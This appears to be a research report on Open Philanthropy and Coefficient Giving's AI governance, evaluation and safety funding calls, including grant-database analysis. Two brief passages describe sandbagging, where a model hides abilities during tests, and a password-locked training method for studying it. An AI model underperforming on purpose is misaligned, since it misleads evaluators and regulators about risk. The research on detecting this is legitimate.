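The call also covered the science of evaluation, which mostly means finding out how far to trust a score. A model's results depend on the instructions and tools that testers give it and on any fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main training. Staff cited *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, which found a gain of 26 percentage points from fine-tuning GPT-4.

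Suppose a company promises stronger security once a model scores 50% on a hacking test. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 56%, the company would have to act even though it had not built a new model, and a government relying on the old result would underestimate the risk. Staff therefore wanted research on how scores grow with efforts like fine-tuning and on when testers should repeat an evaluation.

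A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They can study this by training a model to hide an ability unless it receives a password. Because they know the ability is there, they can check whether testers without the password find it.

#### Who gets to run the tests

The rest of the call concerned access for outside evaluators. AI companies have an incentive to downplay the risks of their models, but giving outsiders direct access can make a model easier to steal. Staff hoped for methods that would let a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the model. They also wanted governance work on who should have the right to test models, what evaluators need to see, and what legal protection they should have.

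The call attracted fewer good ideas for outside access and the science of evaluation than for benchmarks. A week before the deadline, a staff member wrote in *Evals projects I’d like to see* that the team had received many strong benchmark proposals, but that there were still plenty of easy opportunities in the other two areas. The staff member was most excited about access. More than a year later, despite the call, there were still too few groups able to do this work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, listed additional specialized auditors among the new projects that the funder's staff wanted to create by recruiting founders.

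#### Does anyone act on the results?

One commenter on *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the Open Philanthropy post that launched the call, argued that AI companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing", so better evaluations would only support ineffective governance. The commenter also argued that tests like Cybench could not lead to any useful decision.

The staff member who replied did not defend the frameworks, but said that companies were not the main audience for the results and that their voluntary promises should not decide how they deploy AI in the long term. The staff member added that the tests gave some evidence about catastrophic risk but would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. This answer is reasonable as long as governments eventually use the results. Otherwise, better tests would improve knowledge of a danger without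 reducing it.

Open Philanthropy did not publish a total for this call. From 14 April 2025, it invited people with suitable proposals to submit them to the governance call instead. The governance call's grants after that date therefore include some evaluation projects that would have belonged to a separate program a few weeks earlier.

### Capacity building

In August 2024, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, by Rose and Bergal, announced a call with no deadline. This call and a separate program for events and courses on global catastrophic risk replaced the 2021 outreach call. Rose and Bergal wanted the new call to help more people start working on AI risk, support those already in the field, and improve public discussion of transformative AI.

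The capacity-building call covered training programs, events, regular meetups, career advice, shared offices, and media such as books, podcasts and documentaries. Organizations and individuals could apply, including for part-time work. They filled out an application form without first submitting an expression of interest. Rose and Bergal expected to make most decisions within eight weeks.

The governance call also funded training, so the two overlapped. There were three practical differences:

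- **Field:** The governance call was for training in AI governance, while Rose and Bergal would also fund programs in technical safety, information security and the economics of AI.
- **Size:** They welcomed small grants to individuals. Someone who wanted a few thousand dollars for a monthly reading group was eligible here, but was far below the $200,000 a year that the governance team preferred.
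- **Priority:** If a project fitted both calls, Rose and Bergal asked people to apply to the governance call, and their team could redirect applications.

Under that last rule, the organizers of a fellowship for future policy advisers should have applied to the governance team until January 2026, when the governance call closed. After that, the capacity-building call was the obvious public route for such a program. It would not have replaced the governance call for research, because Rose and Bergal did not primarily intend to fund direct work in any field.

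Several examples in the capacity-building call would broaden the field in ways the governance call did not emphasize. They include a retreat for law students, a conference on transformative AI for economists, and another to bring together people who work on AI safety and AI ethics, two communities with different priorities. Open Philanthropy especially wanted events that reached new audiences, though it said it had not funded many events before.

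The training programs that Rose and Bergal gave as real examples were all existing grantees. One was BlueDot Impact, also an example in the governance call. Another, ML4Good, runs short courses on AI safety. Rose and Bergal described these courses as taking place in Europe, and Open Philanthropy described them on a later version of the page as taking place around the world. An existing grantee can thus bring in people from new countries without adding to the number of first-time grantees.

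#### How large were the grants?

UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a March 2026 notice to the university's science faculty, put average grants at around $300,000. The funder's own page gives no average or dollar range, only that awards could be anything from small grants for individuals to multi-year grants for organizations.

The university's figure of $300,000 is best treated as a rough guide for university applicants. In the notice, it follows a remark that Coefficient Giving often provides support for several years, so it may describe the funder's grants in general and not this call. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million in 2025. The average was nearly $1.8 million, far above the university's figure, but a few very large grants may have raised it, so many grants were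 probably much smaller.

UC Santa Cruz also said that decisions usually took three months, longer than the eight weeks Rose and Bergal had promised. Either decisions had become slower or the university was being cautious.

The Santa Cruz notice is more useful as evidence of how the call was publicized. In it, a university office told ordinary scientists about the call. *New Coefficient Giving Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk*, from the University of Washington's demography center (CSDE), advertised the separate program for events. Both had readers well outside the effective altruism movement. But the Santa Cruz notice went out 19 months after the call opened, and nobody has reported whether any of the scientists applied.

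### Technical safety

Of the five calls, only the technical safety call had a published budget. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas within five months, and said it had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The call covered research on the behavior of AI systems, and staff suggested the governance call to people whose proposals did not fit that scope.

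Some of this research still matters for governance. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) included work on whether models can hide dangerous abilities during tests. Such tests are useful to a regulator only if the model does not hide its abilities, so methods for detecting when it does would make the evaluations in the other calls more trustworthy.

Open Philanthropy's technical and governance teams treated newcomers differently. Four months after the governance team raised its standard because so many people had applied, the technical team was asking for more applications. Its staff encouraged researchers who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and told people to submit an expression of interest even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was.

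Other terms were also easier for outsiders. Grants started at around $50,000, a quarter of the governance team's usual minimum for a single year, and an EOI was 300 words. Staff were willing to fund new research organizations, though they set a higher bar for them, while the governance team generally discouraged them.

The choice of topics was less open. Staff acknowledged that their list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", but said they would fund some work outside it. They set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI. Philosophers and political scientists proposing such research had a better chance with the governance team, which wanted strategic analysis.

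Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July for people it had asked to revise their EOIs. It would consider other late submissions only if they were especially strong.

The total awarded through the call is unclear. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a research fellowship with the funder's technical team, the team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. If the planned $40 million was part of that, the call accounted for at most 27% of the total, and most of the money went to grants the team found in other ways. The share would be higher if staff spent more than planned.

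Newcomers are hard to count because a grant to one organization can also support researchers outside it. Through the call, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.1 million to Redwood Research, an established AI safety lab, for its collaborations with outside researchers, according to Good Ventures. Some of those researchers may never have worked with the funder before, but a list of grantees would include only Redwood.

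### Which governance topics had a call of their own

Open Philanthropy's open calls supported evaluation far more than any other governance topic. Evaluation was part of the governance call and the main subject of two others, and the capacity-building and technical safety calls could also fund related work. From November 2023 to January 2026, a little over 26 months, someone with an idea for a benchmark almost always had a call to apply to.

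Several calls also covered security and outside audits. Forecasting was part of both the call on real-world impacts and the governance call's strategic analysis. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed, later ran a separate call on using AI for forecasting, which closed in February 2026.

No research call was dedicated to law, international agreements, the detailed design of government policy or compute governance, although Rose and Bergal thought training in compute governance might be relatively neglected. The calls covered company policy only in part, through the work on audits and access. A legal scholar with a paper on liability for AI accidents could apply to the general governance call during the 18 months or so that it was open, but would have had to reach the staff some other way before and after that. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a call for $10 million to $30 million on global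 health and transformative AI, which Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* described as open to policy work and new organizations.

Among the calls with published totals, most of the money was for people who could build tests or run experiments on AI models, many of whom work in computer science departments. This probably affected who applied. Lawyers, diplomats and public administration specialists had fewer chances to apply, though a funder would need them to broaden AI governance beyond technical research.

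## What the funder reported about demand, staff time and closure

When the governance call opened in July 2024, Open Philanthropy said it did not know how many people would apply. Staff hoped to keep the form open indefinitely but warned that they might pause it if they could not keep up with applications. They set no minimum or maximum number of grants, and planned to fund, or recommend to other donors, every proposal above the program's "general funding bar".

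At that point staff expected money to be the main shortage. In a footnote, they described the field as "very funding-constrained" and predicted that some proposals they liked would go unfunded. They contrasted total funding of under $200 million a year for catastrophic AI risk with about $10 billion for climate work in 2022, but added that the figures were hard to compare. Within three months the call was short of staff time as well.

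### The higher bar of October 2024

On 16 October 2024, 13 weeks after the launch, staff wrote in an update to the call's page that they were "thrilled" by the number of strong applications but overwhelmed by the volume. They would still review every submission, but would reject some EOIs and full proposals that they would previously have taken further.

The update is good evidence about staff time, because a funder gains little by admitting that it will turn away work it likes. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the applications, because the people who called them strong had designed the call and did not say how many they received. Thirty strong applications out of 100 would suggest that the call had reached suitable people, while thirty out of 1,000 would suggest that staff were spending most of their reading time on unsuitable applications.

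Staff raised the bar rather than close the call. A pause would have spared applicants from filling in forms with little chance of success, and staff could have returned to the old standard afterwards. But with the higher bar, an exceptional proposal could still succeed at any time.

The update was still on the page when the call closed 15 months later, with no notice that staff had lowered the bar again. If they never did, the stricter standard applied for about five-sixths of the time the call was open. From April 2025, late evaluation proposals also added to the queue.

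#### Two equal applicants, three months apart

When the bar depends on staff time, equally good applicants can get different answers. Suppose staff can take on ten new proposals a month, and 50 people submit an EOI in September and 100 in December. A researcher whose EOI is better than 85% of the others would be invited in September, when the top 20% go forward, but rejected in December, when only the top 10% do.

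There is a reasonable case for this approach. When staff time is the scarcest resource, investigating one project means not investigating another, and in a busy month the other project is likely to be better. A fixed bar would have left staff with a growing backlog and made applicants wait longer.

But when people applied depended partly on who they knew. The first announcements went to the funder's existing audience, and someone who heard about the call months later was more likely to face the higher bar. Without feedback, that person could not tell whether the problem was a weak idea or the number of applications already waiting.

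Even without favoritism, a higher bar can also hurt applicants the staff don't know more than those they do. Suppose the average application deserves a score of 50, and two applicants submit forms that both look like an 80. Staff know one applicant's earlier work and trust the form almost fully, so they count 90% of the difference from the average and score it 77. They have never heard of the other applicant, so they count only half the difference and score that form 65. Both applicants would clear a bar of 60, but only the familiar one would clear a bar of 70.

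Staff published no scores, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Giving less weight to a one-hour form from an unknown applicant may be correct on average. But a funder that wanted to meet new people would need some way to learn more about promising strangers before rejecting them, and that takes staff time, which Open Philanthropy had run out of.

### The missing counts

In Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) mentioned that the governance team had launched its first request for proposals, covering six subject areas. He gave no figures for the request, such as the number of applications or awards, and did not mention the October update. He did give a total for technical safety research, roughly $50 million in 2024.

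Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which Berger published about six weeks after the call closed, has no count for it either. The letter does have one for technical safety, where giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, or less than $785,000 a grant on average. Neither the closure notice nor the funder's long September 2026 update on its AI work gives the missing count.

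The funder could have published such numbers, as its staff did for the 2021 outreach call. The numbers of EOIs received, full proposals invited and grants made would answer much of the question about demand for the governance call. Separate figures for the months before and after October 2024 would also show how much the bar had moved. The funder's statements establish that demand exceeded staff time, but without these figures outsiders can't tell who applied or whether staff chose well.

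The governance team's difficulty looks less inevitable when compared with the technical safety team's figures. Berger credited the technical team's public call with helping to more than triple its giving, and said staff had changed the approval process for that call to move faster. Other teams were considering similar changes by March 2026, too late for the governance call. The comparison is imperfect, because the technical team had an application deadline and had recently been built up to spend more. Berger had admitted a year earlier that its spending in 2024 was too slow, partly because he had struggled to hire senior people.

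### Why the governance call closed

Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed the governance call on 25 January 2026. The effective altruism opportunities board had already listed that date as the deadline, so applicants had some warning. In the closure notice, staff said they were excited about the applications they had funded. They expected total giving to AI governance to keep growing in 2026, but wanted to spend more time finding and filling gaps that might be critical. They said they would probably open more governance calls, but had not decided when.

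Staff closed the program because they believed their time would do more good elsewhere. They did not blame the applicants or a lack of money. Researchers with no contacts at the funder lost the main public way to apply for governance funding, even though the funder expected to give more of it.

The change had begun earlier, when the head of the governance team advertised in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* for recruiters to headhunt founders. The team hoped to hire several recruiters but expected to struggle to find enough qualified candidates. The post also directed people who wanted funding to a short EOI form, so for a time the funder was seeking founders directly while still inviting applications.

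#### The argument for going out to look

In his March 2026 letter, Berger gave a reason to prefer this approach. He said many of the funder's best grants had been "deeply inframarginal", meaning they did far more good than the weakest grants it was willing to make. In those cases staff first had to recruit a founder or help create an organization. Berger acknowledged that this took much more work per dollar at first, but he thought it could produce larger benefits later because the new organization could put more money to use.

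Whether staff do more good by helping to create new organizations than by running open calls depends partly on how often their attempts succeed. Suppose the next best use of $1 million produces 100 units of good. Funding a proposal from an open call produces 110, a gain of 10. Funding a new organization that staff help to create produces 300, a gain of 200, but takes five times as much staff time. If every attempt succeeds, creating organizations gains 40 units for the same staff time that gains 10 through an open call. If only one attempt in four succeeds, and the money for failed attempts goes to other projects, the expected gain falls to 50 units per attempt, and the two methods gain the same amount for the same staff time.

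The case for proactive grantmaking depends on how often staff succeed in creating something excellent, and Berger gave examples of success but no success rate. One of his examples also supports staying open to small projects. In 2019 the funder made its first grant to what became MATS, the research training program, for $250,000. At the time it was a side project run by students, with five fellows in its first group. Berger wrote that many of the funder's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". A team that raises its standards because it is overwhelmed is likely to reject some projects like this.

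He also warned that a funder taking the proactive approach can come to believe it has all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". Funding any proposal that meets the funder's standard, whatever its strategy, makes the funder more open to what grantees know. An open call can work this way, although the governance call did so only to a limited extent because it focused on catastrophic risk.

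### The forecasting call

The forecasting call closed two weeks after the governance call and had a different outcome. Coefficient Giving asked for AI systems that make better forecasts, and for research and tools that help people reason well about important decisions, such as automated fact-checkers. It planned to award $8 million to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. At those sizes, the money would have funded eight to 100 projects.

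Staff stopped accepting applications on 7 February 2026, as planned. On 25 February they announced that Coefficient Giving was winding down its entire Forecasting Fund. They would still evaluate the proposals they had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than first announced. They had promised replies within six to eight weeks, so someone who applied on the last day would have learned of the cut before a decision was due.

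Forecasting applicants could see a planned budget, and the funder reduced its plans after they applied. The funder never published a budget for the governance call, so outsiders cannot compare its plans in the same way. A call's closure is also a poor guide to the money behind it. The governance call closed while the funder expected to spend more on governance, whereas the forecasting call closed on schedule and the program behind it ended.

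Berger's forecast for AI was too low. In March 2026 he wrote that the funder's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff would put long-term growth first. Six months later, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August alone. Governance is not a named category in these totals, so they don't show whether governance giving grew as staff had expected in January.

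### Calls opened after January 2026

No general AI governance call appears to have replaced the old one by early October 2026, though Coefficient Giving had opened calls on related subjects.

The June 2026 call on global health and AI, which Arizona State University advertised with a closing date of 21 August, was the closest in subject. Staff wanted work that gave particular attention to low- and middle-income countries, and did not want new AI tools for health. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* gave the example of technical assistance to help emerging economies withstand labor market disruption. The governance team would probably have rejected such a project unless the applicant could connect it to a global catastrophe. For about two months, the funder's public calls covered some social effects of AI that the governance team had excluded.

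Another call, for Launchpad Funds, invited people to start or expand funds in global health and wellbeing, so it was no use to a governance researcher.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 the funder returned to public calls for AI safety, this time for people who wanted to start organizations. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* described the program as a search for founders of ambitious initiatives. Besides taking applications through a public form, the funder was setting up a network of talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, contacting people directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organizations.

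Funding came in three sizes, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

- **Pre-seed:** $200,000 to $2 million over nine to 18 months, to develop an idea and build a team.
- **Seed:** $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, to launch and expand an organization.
- **Scale:** $20 million to $200 million or more, for a founding team of the highest caliber or an organization with a strong record.

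Individuals could receive pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity, and successful founders could ask for the next stage of funding within months. People outside the United States could apply. For-profit companies generally had to be public-benefit corporations, whose legal form includes a social purpose.

The table compares Tailwind with the two calls that closed.

| | AI governance | AI for forecasting | Project Tailwind |
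|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Research, training, general support, other projects | Tools and research for forecasting and sound reasoning | New AI safety initiatives |
| Planned total | Not stated | $8 million to $10 million | Not stated |
| Usual grant | $200,000 to $2 million a year at first | $100,000 to $1 million | $200,000 to over $200 million |
| Promised reply | To everyone, within three weeks | Within six to eight weeks | Not to everyone |
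| Status | Closed January 2026 | Closed February 2026, fund winding down | Opened September 2026 |

The funder had apparently prepared for the problem that overwhelmed the governance team. It did not expect to answer every submission. It would automatically filter out ideas not directly related to catastrophic risk from AI, along with text that its systems identified as written by AI, and it might stop accepting submissions if too many arrived. These rules save staff time, but an automatic filter can make mistakes, and applicants who receive no reply cannot tell whether staff rejected their proposal or the filter removed it by mistake.

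#### Does governance work qualify?

Tailwind covers some governance work. Its only stated limit on subject is catastrophic risk from AI, and founders may propose ideas that are not on the funder's list. The funder compared the institutions it wants with aviation's certification authorities and incident investigators, and with independent financial auditors. An organization that audited AI developers or investigated AI accidents would be doing governance work, and the funder said it was particularly excited about founders with auditing experience. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* lists Tailwind under "AI safety & policy", though the board uses that broad category for other calls too.

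The preferred backgrounds lean toward engineering and business. They include machine learning, complex hardware and software, experience founding companies, communication skills and a record of spotting talent. Law, diplomacy and government service are not among them, so people from those professions could still apply but would have less reason to think the call was meant for them.

Tailwind also reversed the governance team's advice against new organizations with broad plans and offered their founders millions of dollars. The funder wanted to hear from people who would start a new team inside an existing organization, too. But a legal scholar who wanted to spend a year writing about liability for AI accidents, without founding anything, would have to seek funding elsewhere or wait for another governance call.

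#### More money, same shortage of time

By September 2026 the funder had made its process much faster. A typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and staff had cut steps that caused delay. They approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Much of the speedup followed a project in spring 2026, after the governance call had closed.

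Even so, staff time remained the main limit on what the funder could do, and the funder expected to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. It was hiring and had recently recruited Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The added staff might eventually make another governance call easier to run, though the funder did not promise one.

A funder with plenty of money and little staff time has a strong reason to make larger grants. If every investigation takes 40 hours, staff give out $5,000 an hour through a $200,000 grant and $500,000 an hour through a $20 million grant. Large grants probably need more checking, which narrows the gap, but it is still likely to be large. Most of the funder's grants of over $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks were made in 2026. Some, such as $160 million for a new alignment research organization, went to new groups, and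 others were renewals for existing grantees. An independent researcher asking for $200,000 would have to be exceptionally promising to compete for the same 40 hours of staff time.

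## What the grant records show about who was funded

Coefficient Giving has not published a list of the grants it made through the governance call. But according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a database with the "vast majority" of its grants, so outsiders can see who received money for AI governance while the call was open. Staff typically add a grant within a few months of making it. In rare cases they leave one out to protect the grantee or its work, and this may well apply to some AI policy grants.

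The database has little detail. An export on the data-sharing site DataHub, *Open Philanthropy Grants*, lists each grant's title, organization, focus area, amount and date. It has no column for the recipient's country, its earlier grants or how staff learned of it. To find these, someone has to read each grant's description and search older records for the recipient's name.

### How to classify a grant

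The database has no category for AI governance. Open Philanthropy filed most governance grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", together with technical research, but it filed some under capacity building, so filtering by the AI label misses them. One was a $400,000 grant to the Effective Institutions Project, a nonprofit that does research, outreach and donor advice on AI governance. Another was a $2.3 million grant to ERA, a British fellowship program, partly for a conference on technical AI governance, according to *ERA*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the funder's records.

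A workable rule is to include a grant if its title or description mentions AI governance, AI policy or a tool for carrying them out. Grants filed under AI also count if the recipient mainly does policy work. The rule excludes grants for benchmarks and alignment research.

The recipient, date, amount and purpose usually come from the grant's entry. The type of institution and the country come from general knowledge of the recipient or from its website. Funding history is harder to determine. Open Philanthropy often ended a description with a sentence such as "This follows our May 2023 support", so a grant without one looks like a first grant.

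That inference is often wrong. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* describes a three-year grant of $5,149,398 and has no such sentence, yet the think tank had received four grants by 2020. This grant almost certainly came later, because the funder was still updating its amount in April 2024. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* has no such sentence either, although Open Philanthropy had funded Oxford researchers for years.

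Even a grant description that mentions earlier support may not list all of it. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* refers to support from December 2021, but Open Philanthropy also made two grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in November 2024.

Three labels are safer than two for recording whether a recipient had an earlier grant. "Yes" means the records contain an earlier grant to the same recipient. "None found" means the funder described the grant without mentioning earlier support, and no earlier grant appears in the other records used here. "Unclear" means the grant appears only as a line in a list, with no funding history.

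A grant's description may also mention an open call. In a January 2022 entry for its technology policy fellowship, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had sought applications and linked to the notice.

### Three grants from late 2024

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, received $636,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* dates the grant to November 2024. Jakob Mökander and his team planned to publish papers, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings. The records show no earlier support for the institute.

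The grant could have come from the call. It was awarded about four months after the call opened, long enough for a proposal to pass through every stage, and $318,000 a year is within the range the governance team preferred for a first grant. But an invited grant could easily have had the same date and size.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Responsible Innovation, an American nonprofit that does AI policy research and education, $3 million over two years for general support. The funder's description of the grant is undated, but it appears in a list between descriptions of grants to the Tony Blair Institute and Pivotal Research, both from November 2024. If the list is in date order, this grant is also from November 2024.

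Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years, again for general support, to an advocacy group called Americans for Responsible Innovation. The similar names and identical terms suggest that the group and the center are related, and the two descriptions may even refer to a single grant, so the center's funding history needs another check. If the advocacy group received a separate, earlier grant, the center was hardly a new contact for Open Philanthropy, though its name was new to the database. General support was also the hardest kind of funding to get through the governance call, so a $3 million grant suggests that staff already had good evidence about the group.

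Pivotal Research, which runs fellowships for students who research global catastrophic risks, received more than one grant. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* lists a £686,000 grant from November 2024. Its description mentions support from May 2023 but omits the $395,608 grant from March 2024, which is listed in Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)*. The funder set the March grant in Swiss francs and the November grant in pounds, so Pivotal may have moved, and the country listed for it in a table could depend on the year.

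The amount also changed, from £663,000 ($836,507) in an earlier copy by Open Philanthropy to £686,000 ($866,446) in the updated description. The amount field still has the old dollar figure, so a total calculated from that field would be about $30,000 too low.

### Governance grants from August 2024

The table below covers 25 database entries for 19 recipients. Some dates are estimates because one source, a list of 25 AI grants by Open Philanthropy, doesn't give dates. The grants in it whose dates appear elsewhere run from May 2025 back to February, and the others probably follow the same order. The August 2024 entries come from Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, and the September entries from its *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*. Most of the mid-2025 entries come from two copies of Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. The entry for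 the largest grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

| Recipient | Type and country | Date | Amount | Purpose | Earlier grant? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Think tank, US | 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support | Yes | Longterm Wiki |
| OpenMined | Nonprofit, US | June 2025 | $10,943,400 | Secure hardware for testing models | Yes | Good Ventures |
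| Center for a New American Security | Think tank, US | June 2025 | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance | Yes | Good Ventures |
| GovAI (six entries) | Research institute, UK | Nov. 2024 to June 2025 | $8,236,820 | General support and field-building | Yes | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| University of Oxford | University, UK | March 2025 | $5,423,018 | Technical AI governance program | Yes | Good Ventures |
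| RAND Corporation | Research organization, US | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | Yes | Good Ventures |
| ERA | Fellowship program, UK | 2025 | $2,344,072 | Fellowships and a conference | Yes | Longterm Wiki |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (two entries) | Nonprofit, US | About Nov. 2024; May 2025 | $91,915 | Research support and a workshop | Yes | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
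| Center for Responsible Innovation | Nonprofit, US | About Nov. 2024 | $3,000,000 | General support | None found | Open Philanthropy |
| Tony Blair Institute | Think tank, UK | Nov. 2024 | $636,000 | Papers, roundtables, briefings | None found | Good Ventures |
| Good Ancestors | Advocacy group, Australia | About Jan. 2025 | $580,236 | Policy on catastrophic risks | None found | Open Philanthropy |
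| Effective Institutions Project | Nonprofit, US | Sept. 2024 | $400,000 | Research, outreach, donor advice | None found | Open Philanthropy |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Think tank, UK | Aug. 2024 | $5,119,246 | General support | Unclear | Good Ventures |
| Global Shield | Advocacy group, international | About Feb. 2025 | $2,320,000 | Policy on catastrophic risks | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
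| SeedAI | Nonprofit, US | Spring 2025 | $1,610,178 | General support | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois | University, US | About Feb. 2025 | $615,000 | Cryptographic proofs for AI audits | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
| Training for Good | Training nonprofit, Europe | Early 2025 | $461,069 | Operating costs and EU policy fellowship | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Think tank, US | Spring 2025 | $240,597 | Export controls on AI chips | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
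| International Conference on Machine Learning | Academic conference, US | June 2025 | $12,545 | Governance workshop | Unclear | Good Ventures |

None of these records mentions an open call. The call is an unlikely source of the grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, because staff would have had to investigate an application and approve more than $5 million within about six weeks of the launch.

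Pivotal is missing from the table because its fellowships cover catastrophic risks in general. Four other grants are missing because their descriptions are undated and the grants could be older than the call. These are $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum, $200,000 for the AI Standards Lab, and $39,000 for a professor at San José State University. The San José State grant is small and went to a university outside the usual elite, so it would suggest broader reach if someone could date it and trace how it came about.

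About 95% of the money in the table went to recipients in the United States and Britain. None of the 19 recipients appears to be based in Asia, Africa or Latin America, although the call was open to applicants from every country. The institutions are mostly think tanks and policy nonprofits, as in 2020.

### Counts and dollars

If a funder makes six grants of $0.3 million to new grantees and four of $3 million to repeat grantees, the new grantees receive 60% of the grants and 13% of the money ($1.8 million of $13.8 million).

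The count shows how many groups got a start, and the money gives a better idea of which ones can hire people and keep working for several years. Both figures matter because the count alone would make the program look as if it mostly served newcomers, while the money alone would make it look as if it hardly reached them.

The actual grants have a similar pattern:

| Earlier grant? | Recipients | Database entries | Money | Share of money |
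|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 14 | $49.4 million | 77% |
| None found | 4 | 4 | $4.6 million | 7% |
| Unclear | 7 | 7 | $10.4 million | 16% |

If only the four recipients in the middle row were new, newcomers made up 21% of recipients and received 7% of the money. If the seven unclear ones were also new, those shares were 58% and 23%. Repeat grantees received $6.2 million on average, more than five times the average for the four apparent newcomers.

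Counting recipients is better than counting entries. GovAI alone has six entries in eight months, and Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* shows that one of them combines two grants. If the funder had paid GovAI once instead, newcomers would have made up a larger share of entries even with no more of them funded.

The classification rules affect the result too:

- BlueDot Impact received $25,649,888 in June 2025 for its courses, some of which cover AI governance. Counting that grant would lower the newcomers' maximum share of the money from 23% to 17%.
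- Treating Oxford's governance initiative as a new grantee, separate from the university, would raise it to 32%.
- If the four undated grants were all recent and all went to newcomers, adding them would raise it to 28%.

With any one of these changes, repeat grantees still received more than two-thirds of the money in this set of grants. The set is incomplete, especially for the second half of 2025, so the exact shares could change.

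A repeat grantee may also have been a newcomer recently. OpenMined, which builds tools for studying private data without exposing it, received $28,320 in April 2022, according to Good Ventures. Three years later it received nearly 400 times as much. If the governance call found groups that later grow like this, most of their money will appear in the database as repeat funding. A single year's shares therefore understate what a good first grant can lead to.

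### Comparison with grants before the call

In 2020, 7 to 10 of the 17 governance grants (41% to 59%) went to apparent newcomers. Of the 25 entries in the later table, 4 to 11 (16% to 44%) were for apparent newcomers. By this measure, Open Philanthropy funded newcomers somewhat less often after the call opened than in 2020.

A lower share of first-time grantees does not show that the call failed. In 2020 the funder had supported few governance groups, so almost any new project meant a new grantee. As the number of past grantees grows, renewals make up more of the list. The 2020 list also came from the staff member who made many of the grants, while the later table is based on grant titles and descriptions.

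A comparison by money needs grants with known amounts. Six from the years between give a rough idea:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Earlier grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, for its AI Index | September 2021 | $78,000 | Yes |
| Wilson Center | January 2022 | $2,011,251 | Yes |
| OpenMined | April 2022 | $28,320 | Unclear |
| Center for a New American Security | Probably July 2022 | $5,149,398 | Yes |
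| Centre for International Governance Innovation, Canada | July 2024 | $300,000 | None found |
| Talos Network | July 2024 | $662,378 | None found |

Good Ventures lists the Stanford grant, and Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative* lists the Canadian one. If OpenMined was new, newcomers received half of these grants and 12% of the money. That share of the money is within the 7% to 23% range for the later period.

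Six grants, not chosen at random, are far too few to measure a trend. They do show that Open Philanthropy was already giving small first grants to new policy groups, and much larger sums to established ones, before the call could have had any effect. The Talos and Canadian grants both date from the month the call opened, so staff probably found both groups by other means. A few similar grants in 2025 would therefore not be good evidence that the call brought in people staff would otherwise have missed.

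Grants to established groups also grew. The Center for a New American Security's 2025 grant was 62% larger than its previous one and covered the same length of time. Even if the call had doubled the money for newcomers, renewals of this size could have kept the newcomers' share of the total low.

### First-time grantees with existing ties

A recipient that is new to the database can still be well known to the funder's staff, because earlier money may have come through another organization. Before Oxford's AI governance initiative received its $5.4 million, Open Philanthropy had apparently given $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles practical support for researchers, to pay for research activities at Oxford. Searching for Oxford as the recipient would not find that grant.

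Fellowship entries can also hide earlier payments. Open Philanthropy's 2022 technology policy fellowship has a single entry for $2,869,940, but the money went to individual fellows and some of the organizations that hosted them. A think tank that received some of this money could appear to have received its first grant in 2025.

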